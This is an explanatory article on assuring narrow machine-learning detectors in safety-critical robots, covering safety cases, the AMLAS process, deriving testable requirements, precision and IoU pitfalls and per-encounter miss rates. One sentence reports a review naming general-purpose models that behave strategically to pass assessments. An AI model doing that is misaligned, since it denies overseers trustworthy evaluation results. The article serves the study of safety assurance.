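# Assuring purpose-specific AI models in safety-critical robots: requirements, testing and robustness analysis

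## What is a purpose-specific model, and why is it thought easier to assure than a general-purpose one?

A purpose-specific model is a trained model built for one defined task with a fixed set of outputs, such as finding people in camera images. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and can serve many tasks. The usual example in robotics is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Both kinds now run on machines that share space with people, and some of those machines can injure someone when the model makes a mistake.

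Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could cause death, serious damage to property or damage to the environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes this definition from older safety engineering. Assurance means giving good reasons to trust such a system before it goes into use. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, quoted by the consultancy NCC Group (2026), defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) says that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and warns that everyday techniques do not scale up in rigour.

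Many safety engineers expect this confidence to be easier to reach for a purpose-specific model than for a general-purpose one. The example of a single machine shows why they expect this and where the expectation is doubtful.

### From the camera to the brakes

A driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk must stop for anyone in its path. A camera on the front captures image frames, and software evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and scales each frame down. A neural network called an object detector then lists the people and things in the frame. A tracker links the detections from one frame to the next and estimates where each object is heading. A decision component compares those estimates with the vehicle's planned path and commands the brakes if they meet. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) draw essentially this chain for a self-driving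 car in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

Working machines follow the same pattern with variations. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites that relies mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its software groups the laser points into objects, tracks them, and checks for collisions using each object's predicted movement, the forklift's speed and deceleration, and a minimum safety distance. After an emergency stop, the forklift stays where it is until an operator intervenes. The small laboratory robot in *Real-time Robotics Situation Awareness for Accident Prevention in Industry* (2024) depends more directly on a trained detector. One camera feeds a network called YOLOv8, and a single piece of decision software stops the robot when a person in view lacks safety equipment. The trials showed that the system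 works, but they involved only two test subjects in an area of two metres by three and did not establish how often it fails.

The detector does not control the brakes directly, and the same network could be harmless on a slow cart but dangerous on a fast forklift. Whether one of its errors hurts anyone depends on how many frames the error lasts, how fast the vehicle is moving, and whether an independent sensor also triggers the stop, as in the camera-and-lidar design that *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes for an orchard robot.

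### Boxes, labels and scores

A colour frame from an ordinary high-definition camera contains about 6.2 million numbers, three colour values for each of its 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The detector reduces these to a short list. Each entry has the coordinates of a box around something in the image, a class label from a fixed list (person, forklift, pallet) and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

Paterson and colleagues conceptually split the job into finding the boxes and then labelling their contents, and either step can go wrong. The detector may produce no box for a person who is there (a miss) or a box where no person exists (a false alarm). It may also put the box in the wrong place, or place it correctly around a person but label the person "pallet".

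The detector gives each box a score, and the rest of the software acts only on boxes that score above a threshold the developers choose. Suppose three people are in view and their boxes score 0.92, 0.61 and 0.34. The detector also labels a coat on a hook (0.55) and a stack of cartons (0.28) as people. At a threshold of 0.5, the vehicle reacts to two people and the coat, so it misses one person and raises one false alarm. At 0.7, it ignores the coat but also misses a second person. At 0.3, it reacts to all three people and the coat. No threshold gives a perfect result, because the coat scores higher than the third person. Only a better detector or better images would fix that. The score is also not strictly a probability, so the developers have to measure whether nine in ten of the boxes that score 0.9 contain a person.

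For a vehicle that must stop for people, the obvious choice is a low threshold. The factory robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses a similar setting. A neural network predicts how much of the space around the workstation is occupied. The robot stops if the prediction exceeds 0.1% in the inner zone, and slows to 70% of its normal speed if it exceeds 0.1% only in the outer zone. This threshold applies to a share of space rather than a confidence score, but lowering it likewise reduces misses and increases needless stops. The robot slowed or stopped repeatedly as workers came to load and unload materials. The paper presents the monitor as a research prototype and makes no claim to certification.

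False alarms can be dangerous too. Paterson and colleagues point out that a car that brakes for a nonexistent stop sign risks being hit from behind. In a warehouse, a sudden stop can shift a load, and staff who watch a vehicle stop for coats all day may try to bypass the function. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who have trained several acceptable models plot each one's misses against its false alarms and choose from those with the best available trade-offs. That choice is a safety decision, and someone has to justify it by the effect each type of error has on the vehicle.

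### Hazards, requirements and the assurance case

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a hazard as a situation which could give rise to harm, and gives the example of a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose. For the warehouse vehicle, one hazard is that it drives towards a person too fast to stop in time.

A safety requirement states what the system must do to keep the risk from a hazard acceptable, such as "the vehicle shall stop before it touches any person in its path." This requirement applies to the whole vehicle. Engineers must then account for factors such as braking distance and frame rate to turn it into a numerical target for a network.

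Requirements hold only under stated conditions, which are described in the operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from automated driving, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) quotes the purpose of an ODD as describing the "specific operating domain(s)" in which a system "is designed to properly operate". The vehicle's ODD might specify indoor aisles with level floors, lighting between two stated levels, a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and trained staff on foot but no visitors. If the owner later sends the vehicle to a rainy loading yard, the requirements and their tests no longer apply.

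An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard. An assurance case has three kinds of part. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds people in the aisles often enough for the vehicle to stop". Evidence is a record such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the part people most often leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case for an advanced AI system that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning to connect them. The same mistake in the warehouse would be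 to report the number of misses on ten thousand test images without giving any reason to think that the images resemble the warehouse.

British regulators turned to safety cases after accidents. The nuclear industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Habli and colleagues explain that a regulator can set the goal, but in a fast-changing industry the developers and operators know best how to reach it, and detailed rules would lag behind the technology. This makes the method attractive for machine learning. They also acknowledge that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, as the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006 found. Critics note the lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and organisations adopt them largely because they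 seem sensible.

### Why the methods for ordinary software do not carry over

For decades, engineers have assured safety-critical software by writing down what the program must do, turning that specification into code, and having reviewers trace each part of the code back to a line of the specification. They then run tests that exercise the program's branches. Standards require more thorough checking when the consequences of a failure would be worse.

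A trained detector has no such text to check. In supervised learning, the developers collect a training set of n pairs, T = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an image and each y is the correct answer, which for a detector means boxes and labels, usually added by hand. The pairs come from an unknown function y = f(x), which here is whatever a careful human would mark in the image. Training adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, to find a function h that approximates f. The adjustments aim to reduce a loss, which measures how far h's answers are from the correct ones.

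Nobody writes h down in readable form. A reviewer can check the code that runs it, but the same code would run both a detector that finds people reliably and one that misses anyone who crouches. The two differ in their weights, which have no meaning that a reviewer could compare with a requirement. There is also no written specification of what makes an image patch a person, because nobody can state it in terms of pixel values. If somebody could, there would be little need for learning. The training examples take the place of the specification, so a gap in them, such as too few pictures of people kneeling beside a shelf, is a gap in the specification that inspecting the code would not reveal. Good results on the training images are not enough either, because h must generalise, meaning that it must also work on images that were not used in training.

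Paterson and colleagues conclude that established software assurance methods "are not applicable" to machine-learning components, though this is a little too strong if applied to all of safety engineering. Hazard analysis, version control and testing of the assembled machine still apply, and McDermid and colleagues describe most approaches to AI in vehicles and aircraft as extensions of established practice. The established methods fail at the middle step, which goes from specification to code to review.

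Paterson and colleagues instead propose AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which they developed at the University of York. It has six stages. Scoping establishes which of the robot's safety requirements apply to the trained component, and in what system and environment. Requirements assurance turns these into requirements that developers can measure on a model. Data management covers what the training and test data must contain. Model learning documents how the developers built the model and the reasons for their choices. Model verification checks the finished model on data that its developers did not use. Model deployment shows that the model still meets its requirements on the robot's own hardware, and sets up monitoring for after deployment. Each stage produces documents and part of the safety case, and the team returns to an earlier stage if a result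 is bad. In a footnote, they say they are "primarily concerned with traditional ML components", such as networks that classify images, and not with generative models such as large language models.

### How narrowness helps

That restriction is no accident. Nearly every AMLAS stage needs something that a narrow task supplies.

Assurance starts with the hazards, and if a component does only one job, engineers can work through what happens when that job goes wrong. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite carrying a network that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. The analysis identifies two hazards, which are that the services miss a fire or that they go to one that does not exist. These lead to four numerical requirements, including that the service identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captures and locate each within 200 metres. The list of hazards is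 short because the network has a fixed set of outputs. It can only report the location of a fire, so engineers do not have to consider failures such as bad advice about evacuation.

Developers can also use an identified hazard to shape training. In another example from the same paper, a model recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of one type of drug can cause severe harm. The first version of the model recommended a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, while clinicians had made one in 3%. The developers added the relative change in dose as an input and penalised changes above a set size in the loss. Retraining reduced the model's rate to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and fewer large changes do not by themselves prove that patients do better. But an outsider can trace every step from the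 harm to the requirement, the training and the measured result.

The environment matters as much as the task, because a test result is evidence of safety only if the test resembles the use. For the warehouse vehicle, the team can visit the aisles, measure the light and photograph the staff. The makers of a general-purpose model have no specific site to study. Habli and colleagues define such a model as one created without explicit consideration of the final system it will serve, which they regard as at odds with the long-established principle that safety depends on context. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on force. In the factory the people in danger are mostly maintenance staff, so it needs a reliable way to switch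 off autonomy before anyone comes near.

This difficulty predates AI. Car makers have a procedure for analysing a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues report from their own experience with an electric motor that this is hard, because the analysis has to cover every possible arrangement, such as one motor per wheel or one on the rear axle. A vision-language model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor can.

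The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument proposed by Habli and colleagues has three levels. The top level is an ethical argument about who gains from a system and who bears its risks, the next is a safety argument for the whole system, and the lowest is an argument for each model inside it. For a purpose-specific model, the lowest-level argument follows AMLAS. For a general-purpose model, it deals with capabilities and draws its evidence from evaluations, audits and red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour. A warehouse operator could not learn from such evidence how often the model overlooks a person half hidden behind a pallet, though it can bear on whether the model would help somebody build a weapon. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* similarly criticises most audits of algorithms for examining general properties without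 regard to operating conditions, whereas an aviation authority approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. It proposes writing an ODD for general AI systems too. If that works, part of the advantage of narrow models comes from documenting the context of use, which developers could also do for a broader model in a specific job.

A second part of the advantage would remain. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is fit to fly because engineers made sound decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They are criticising safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models, which tend to rely on the absence of dangerous behaviour in tests of the finished product. A company that trains its own person detector can show why it chose its images, who labelled them and what it changed after a poor result, but one that buys access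 to a closed general-purpose model can show hardly any of this. In *What's Your Context*, which is written for engineers in that position, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) say that the complexity of the models' development can exceed the bounds of established, context-specific methods.

Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026), in *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI*, a paper for the Lloyd's Register Foundation that draws on a review of 333 sources, say that the breadth of general-purpose systems creates barriers to assuring them for narrow safety-critical uses. The two barriers they name are models that behave strategically to pass assessments and models that present wrong guesses as answers. They say only that narrow AI and small models "may be easier to safely assure", and they list this as a question for further investigation. The case for narrow models is a good engineering argument,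 but it does not rest on a measured comparison of two systems doing the same job.

### Where the line blurs

The argument is weakest where it moves from a narrow task to a bounded problem. A fixed output set limits what the detector can report, but not what can appear in front of the camera. A single high-definition frame has 6.2 million values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible frames has almost 15 million digits. Hardly any of these frames look like a warehouse, but those that do are still far too many to list, because people carry boxes in front of their faces, kneel, fall, wear reflective jackets and stand behind plastic film. Paterson and colleagues accept that nobody can provide a complete set of inputs for a vision system in an open environment. The operational design domain (ODD) helps by excluding rain and visitors, but it cannot list every posture a person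 might take.

The list of hazards can also be incomplete, even for a very narrow tool. AMLAS assumes that the wider safety process has correctly identified the requirements that fall on the component. When developers applied it to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, deployment revealed hazards that had not been identified during design. In one, the system classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue.

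Few teams train a detector from scratch. They usually start from a pretrained backbone, the large front part of a network that has already learned to extract features such as edges and textures from another collection of images, and then train it further on their own. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, the team starts from a network used on an autonomous truck, reasoning that driving scenes resemble one another and training will go faster. The finished detector is purpose-specific by definition, because it has one task and a fixed output set, but part of what it learned came from data that the team may never have seen. Habli and colleagues provide for this with an optional link from the argument for the purpose-specific model to one for the general-purpose model beneath it. The evidence needed for that second argument may be unavailable, since Coldicutt and colleagues observe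 that organisations that buy AI tools frequently lack the information about training data that a meaningful risk assessment needs.

Open-vocabulary detectors, also called open-set detectors, have no fixed list of labels. The user supplies a phrase or a picture, and the model looks for matches. McDonald and Yu, engineers at Boston Dynamics, describe how they gave such a model to Spot, the company's four-legged robot, so that it could recognise carts, wires and ladders. Spot's existing map, built from depth data, could not show that a cart would roll away underfoot, and the engineers could not predict every hazard at a customer's site. This illustrates a drawback of narrow models, because a detector with a fixed list can be thoroughly tested for everything on the list and still be useless against a hazard that isn't on it. With the new model, adding a hazard takes only a few images or a short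 description.

In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same shift across robotics, from closed lists of classes to recognition of objects new to the robot. They argue that exhaustive specification and testing before use become infeasible once tasks and surroundings are open-ended, and they want separate safety layers that the model cannot bypass. Their conclusion concerns robots with open-ended tasks. A vehicle that only has to stop for people in known aisles still has a narrow task, even if its detector accepts text. Habli and colleagues likewise base the kind of argument a model needs on its intended use.

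An open-vocabulary detector with its prompt fixed at "person" can be treated as purpose-specific in one respect, because it has one task and one output, and a team can test it in the warehouse like any other detector. The team still knows little about how the model was developed. The prompt is also part of the design. If a site manager changes it to "worker in a yellow vest" to stop the vehicle halting for coats, the weights stay the same, but the earlier test results no longer apply to the detector that controls the brakes.

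## How does a safety requirement on the robot become one the network can be tested against?

A test result supports a safety claim only if someone has first worked out what result the machine needs. Suppose a robot must meet the requirement "The vehicle shall stop before it touches any person in its path". A test on labelled images can check the boxes and scores the network outputs, but not whether the vehicle stops in time. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a component's output and the explicit requirements that developers can build and test against. The first two stages of AMLAS cover the steps from the robot's safety requirement to one the network can be tested against.

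Paterson and colleagues work through these steps for a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. A warehouse vehicle needs the same steps, and the stop-sign example is short enough for a reader to check each one.

### From missed signs to SR1, SR2 and SR3

The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign, enters a junction at speed and hits another vehicle. Engineers first decide how many misses per 1,000 miles they can tolerate. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting this limit by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing the limit by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles gives the tolerable probability of missing any one of them. The paper doesn't specify either number, but if the limit were one miss and the car met 200 signs, the tolerable probability would be 1 in 200.

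The detector gets more than one chance at each sign. It receives a series of frames as the car approaches, and the decision component can act once enough of them contain a detection. How many are enough depends on the frame rate and on the rule in the decision component. The distance at which the detections must arrive depends on the car's top speed and on its worst braking on a bad road. From these factors Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements (SR) for the detection component:

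- **SR1:** it correctly detects any stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** the probability that it reports a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1% in each frame.
- **SR3:** it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR3 matters because a car that misjudges a sign's position can apply it to the wrong traffic. If it assigns a sign on a motorway exit to the main carriageway, it may stop abruptly among fast vehicles. SR3 allows an error of 1.2 metres in either direction, but the direction also matters. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to failures of the whole vehicle, groups distance errors that make a dangerous scene look safe with misses, and those that make a safe scene look dangerous with false alarms. By that reasoning, placing a sign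 too far away is a kind of miss, because the car brakes late.

None of the three requirements mentions machine learning. At this stage AMLAS keeps them independent of the technology, so they would apply equally to a hand-written program. But they depend on the rest of the car. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a redundant component without machine learning can reduce the burden on the detector, and the requirements should reflect this. SR2 also depends on the decision component. At 30 frames a second, a 1% chance per frame allows about 18 phantom signs a minute. That rate is acceptable only if the decision component ignores isolated detections, so a change to that component could make SR2 inadequate even if the detector stayed the same.

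The wording of a requirement needs as much care as its numbers. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the same example to ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Its version of SR2 requires that, where no sign exists, the component shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame". This may mean that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, which matches the journal paper. It could equally mean that the detector must not report a nonexistent sign with a score above 0.99, in which case a detector that reported one at 0.98 in every frame would pass.

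### How testers score a detector

In the second stage of AMLAS, the team turns the component requirements into requirements on the trained model, which must cover at least performance and robustness. For performance, Paterson and colleagues choose mean average precision, which combines simpler measures and is the most common summary score for object detectors.

Testers first need a rule for when a box is in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted box shares with the hand-drawn box, divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the side, they share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. A test counts a detection as correct if its IoU exceeds a set limit, often 0.5.

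With that rule, testers can count correct detections, false alarms and misses:

precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false alarms)

recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + misses)

Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Both change with the score threshold. In the earlier warehouse example, the detector gave the boxes around three people scores of 0.92, 0.61 and 0.34, and it gave a coat 0.55 and a stack of cartons 0.28.

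| Threshold | People found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Average precision combines all the thresholds into one number, the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, a tester gradually lowers the threshold, records the precision each time another real object is detected, and averages these values, counting zero for any object that is never detected. For the three people, the values are 1, 1 and 0.75, so the average precision is 0.92. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all classes, and some benchmarks also average over several IoU limits.

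Paterson and colleagues set two machine-learning requirements, MLR1 and MLR2. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. Because this requirement covers only one class, the mean is over a single value. MLR2 requires the model to satisfy MLR1 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

### A detector that passes MLR1 and fails SR1

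A detector can pass MLR1 and still fail SR1. In a hypothetical example that is not from the paper, a detector finds 92% of the stop signs within 80 metres, places every box correctly and raises no false alarms. Each sign it finds contributes a precision of 1 and each sign it misses contributes 0, so its average precision is 0.92. It passes MLR1 comfortably but fails SR1, which requires 95%.

Raising the limit in MLR1 to 0.95 would rule out this detector, but meeting the new limit would still not show that the car finds 95% of signs. Average precision cannot exceed the share of signs that the detector finds at its lowest threshold, so a score of 0.95 guarantees that it finds 95% of them at some threshold. But the car runs at one particular threshold, where the detector may find fewer. For example, the warehouse detector in the table has an average precision of 0.92 but misses one person in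 three at a threshold of 0.5.

The score also depends on how common stop signs are in the test images. Suppose a detector only just meets SR1 and SR2. In 10,000 frames, half of which show a stop sign, it finds 4,750 signs and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision is 99%. In 10,000 frames of ordinary driving, of which perhaps 100 show a sign, it finds 95 signs and raises 99 false alarms, so its precision is 49%. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate per frame are the same in both tests. A team could therefore move a model across the 0.90 threshold by changing the share of test images that show a sign.

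A high IoU also does not ensure an accurate position on the road. Suppose the car estimates distance from the height of the box, and a stop sign 80 metres away appears 9.4 pixels high. A box one pixel too short has an IoU of about 0.89 with the true box, and most tests would count it as correct. But the car would place the sign about 9.5 metres too far away, roughly eight times the limit in SR3. A car with a second way of measuring distance would do better, but the IoU score would not reflect the improvement.

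Paterson and colleagues recognise that the 0.90 needs justification. They propose calculating distances from the development images and showing that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates SR3. As worded, this check would show only that boxes bad enough to fail MLR1 also fail SR3. The safety case needs the converse, that boxes bad enough to fail SR3 also fail MLR1. Otherwise, a model could pass its test while placing signs in the wrong place. Hawkins repeats the check in the same form.

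Requirement validation must therefore show that every model that passes MLR1 and MLR2 also meets SR1, SR2 and SR3 when it runs at the threshold set in the car. This is the last check before the team relies on the model requirements. In two common approaches from AMLAS, domain experts review the documents, or engineers simulate a system that meets the model requirements in a set of driving scenarios. The simulation should use the worst detector that the requirements permit, because a typical one would show only that some passing models are safe.

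The simplest fix is to set a separate requirement for each of the three quantities. The team could require a recall of at least 0.95 at the chosen threshold for signs on the planned path within 80 metres, and set limits on false detections per frame and on position error in metres. Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance, and they list how to choose precise metrics for model safety requirements as an open question. The 0.90 is best read as an illustration. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues go further and call mAP unsuitable for this purpose because it obscures safety-critical errors. They prefer plain counts of misses and false alarms.

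Even a plain count of errors treats all errors of one kind as equally serious. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 mph goes a little slowly, while one that misreads it as 70 mph may crash, but an accuracy score counts each misreading as one error.

MLR2 needs a similar correction. A model could score 0.95 on the many images taken in clear weather and 0.50 on the few taken in dense fog, and still average more than 0.90 over the whole set. If the model is meant to reach 0.90 in each listed condition, the requirement must include the words "in each".

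### From frames to encounters

SR1 limits missed frames, but the chain began with a limit on missed signs. An encounter, meaning one occasion on which the robot meets an object it must detect, usually covers many frames. The paper does not show how it gets from a tolerable rate of missed encounters to the figure of 95% of frames.

A robot travels at 2 metres per second towards a person who is standing still. It takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

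d = v·t + v² ÷ 2a = 2 × 0.2 + 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2.4 metres.

If the detector can detect a person up to 6 metres away, the robot covers 3.6 metres between the first possible detection and the last point where it can brake in time. That takes 1.8 seconds, or 18 frames at 10 frames a second. If the detector missed the person in 5% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all 18 would be 0.05¹⁸, or about 4 in 10²⁴.

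Suppose the detector never recognises one person in 1,000, perhaps because of unusual protective clothing. This adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the miss rate per frame, a change most tests would not detect, but it makes the chance of missing a whole encounter at least 1 in 1,000. In the extreme case, a detector that always detects 19 people out of 20 and never detects the twentieth also has a miss rate of 5% per frame, and it fails in one encounter in 20. The 5% figure does not show how the misses are grouped, so it cannot be used to tell these detectors apart.

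The figure of 18 frames also holds only if the person does not walk towards the robot. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that workers in their factory walk at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, the person in the example would cover about 3.5 metres towards the robot during the 2.2 seconds in which it reacts and brakes. The robot itself travels 2.4 metres in that time, so together they use up 5.9 of the 6 metres. The detector then has time for one frame at most, which leaves no room for the missed frames that SR1 allows.

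Misses come in groups, often for reasons that engineers can identify. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety-case template for perception in automated driving, breaks a dangerous sequence of errors into single-frame error patterns, separately for each condition that causes them. Its example is a detector that puts an oncoming car in the wrong place. Under the template, if rain or snow interferes with the detector, the errors can be treated as independent within that condition. If the car's reflective surface causes the errors, they persist from frame to frame, so multiplying their probabilities is not valid.

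Kurzidem and colleagues faced this problem with a real detector. Their system watches the area around a robot arm and must stop the arm when a person comes near. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in 2,520 test frames, or about 25%. The test set was deliberately hard, with people partly hidden or fully covered. The safety target was Performance Level b, one of the graded reliability levels in machinery standards, which they interpret as fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculated that the system must combine nine consecutive frames to get from the 25% miss rate to this target, because 0.2518⁹ is below 10⁻⁵.

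They state that the calculation holds only if the frames are statistically independent. Their own examples make this hard to believe, since a person tying a shoe or carrying a large box looks much the same for nine frames in a row. The inequality also mixes units, with a probability per nine-frame block on the left and a rate per hour on the right. At 10 frames a second, an hour with someone always in view contains 4,000 such blocks. Even if the frames were independent, the system would miss a person for a whole block about 0.016 times an hour, some 1,600 times the limit.

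Driving simulations support a requirement on the length of gaps between detections. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car follows another vehicle while its perception fails in controlled ways. More frequent detection raised the share of runs without a collision, but only until the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time. Above that level, the length of the gaps had a much larger effect than how often the car detected the vehicle. The 75% figure is specific to that simulated car and its tracker, and would be different for another machine.

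With a tracker, a team can state the longest run of missed detections that is still safe. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker remembers an object through a few misses but drops it after nine in a row, and five further misses lead to a crash. From this, a team could write a requirement that the share of encounters in which the detector misses the vehicle ahead for 14 consecutive frames shall not exceed a stated limit. This requirement is directly connected to the hazard and remains valid whether or not the misses are independent.

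A limit per encounter can also come directly from a safety target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses the example of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, which has to recognise one type of sign. The safety analysis allows the sign detection to malfunction in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000. A malfunction is either failing to confirm a sign that is there or confirming one that is not. If each operation involved one sign, a detector that failed to recognise one sign in 1,000 at every distance would malfunction five times as often as allowed, however well it did on the other 999. The derivation assumes, among other simplifications, that nothing in view could be mistaken for the sign. This removes an obvious cause of false alarms, so the safety case would need separate evidence that the assumption holds on a real airfield.

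Requirements on encounters are harder to test. A recording of 18,000 frames sounds generous, but at 18 frames each it holds only 1,000 encounters.

### Giving more weight to dangerous errors

The usual metrics for detectors count a missed person at the far end of a hall the same as a missed person directly in front of the wheels. Safety-weighted metrics try to correct this. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single score that accounts for each object's speed, orientation, distance and size, and for the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) combines an object score, based on how critical each object is and how severe a collision would be, with a lane-detection score. Testers can apply EPSM to single frames or to tracker output.

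Weights can change which detector scores better. In a made-up example, ten people are in view, and one of them is close to the robot and in its path. A tester gives that person a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1 each, for a total of 19. Detector A misses only the near person, and detector B misses two distant ones. Ordinary recall is 90% for A and 80% for B. Weighted recall is 47% for A (9 out of 19) and 89% for B (17 out of 19). The choice between the detectors should be based on the weighted scores.

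The weighted score is less suitable as a pass mark. Someone has to defend the choice of 10 over 5 or 50, and many easy successes can still offset a serious miss. Requiring a score above 0.9 has the same logical problem as MLR1 until someone shows that every detector above that score stops the robot in time. *EPSM* cautions that it cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses a cruder rule that is easier to trace to a hazard: a miss is hazardous only inside a marked region of interest in the image. For the warehouse vehicle, the team could calculate such a region from the planned path and stopping distance, then set a separate limit on misses within it. The region would need a margin for people about to step into it.

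### The chain at a pedestrian crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) extends the chain through the data to a trained detector. It starts from a requirement on the whole car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. For the detector, this becomes RQ1, which requires it to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. More precisely, the detector should miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five (RQ1.1) and locate each one within 50 centimetres (RQ1.2).

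A reader can check the reasoning because it is written down. The 50 metres is meant to be the distance a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour needs to stop comfortably if it slows by 20 kilometres per hour each second. At that rate, the car stops in three seconds and covers only 25 metres. It would take 1.5 seconds to cover the other 25 metres at full speed, which might be a sensible allowance for detecting the pedestrian and deciding to brake. The requirement may therefore be safe, but its derivation does not include that allowance.

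RQ1.1 has two possible meanings. If it applies to any five consecutive frames, the detector can miss at most one of them, which fits the explanation that the next component ignores changes lasting a single frame. If it applies to the approach as a whole, the detector could miss 30 frames in a row during a five-second approach at 30 frames a second. The car would travel 17 metres in that one second without detecting the pedestrian.

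Gauerhof and colleagues use these requirements to derive others for the data. If labellers miss a pedestrian in the training images, the network may learn to miss similar ones, so RQ16 requires every person to be labelled correctly. If a labelled box cuts off an arm, a model could appear to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it does not, so RQ14 requires each box to contain the entire person. Huge boxes would satisfy RQ14 but leave the car no free space to drive in, so RQ15 allows boxes at most 10% larger than the smallest that fits.

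The team then checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, and a detector trained on it against the requirements. Most of the images showed pedestrians very close to the car, so the team could not use the collection to assess how well the detector works at 50 metres. The detector's log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over settings that allow different numbers of false alarms per image, was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. For unobstructed pedestrians, it was 8% at heights of 100 to 200 pixels and 47% at 50 to 75 pixels. Distant people look small, so the 47% rate, which the overall figure obscures, is probably the most relevant to RQ1.

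Gauerhof and colleagues could not evaluate RQ1.1. The labels in JAAD follow each pedestrian from frame to frame, but they did not have the software to measure the detector's misses in the same way. The requirement closest to the car's safety therefore had no result, and the result they had was for a measure that no requirement mentions. They conclude that a public dataset like JAAD is not sufficient for their scenario. This negative finding is a good argument for their method, because a team with only the miss rates would not have known what evidence was missing.

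### What traceability records, and where it stops

Traceability means recording links from each hazard to a requirement, from the requirement to data and a test, and from the test to its result. A reviewer can follow these links forward from the hazards to check that every requirement has been tested, though hazards that the safety analysis left out will not appear. The reviewer can also work back from a failed test to find which safety claims are no longer supported.

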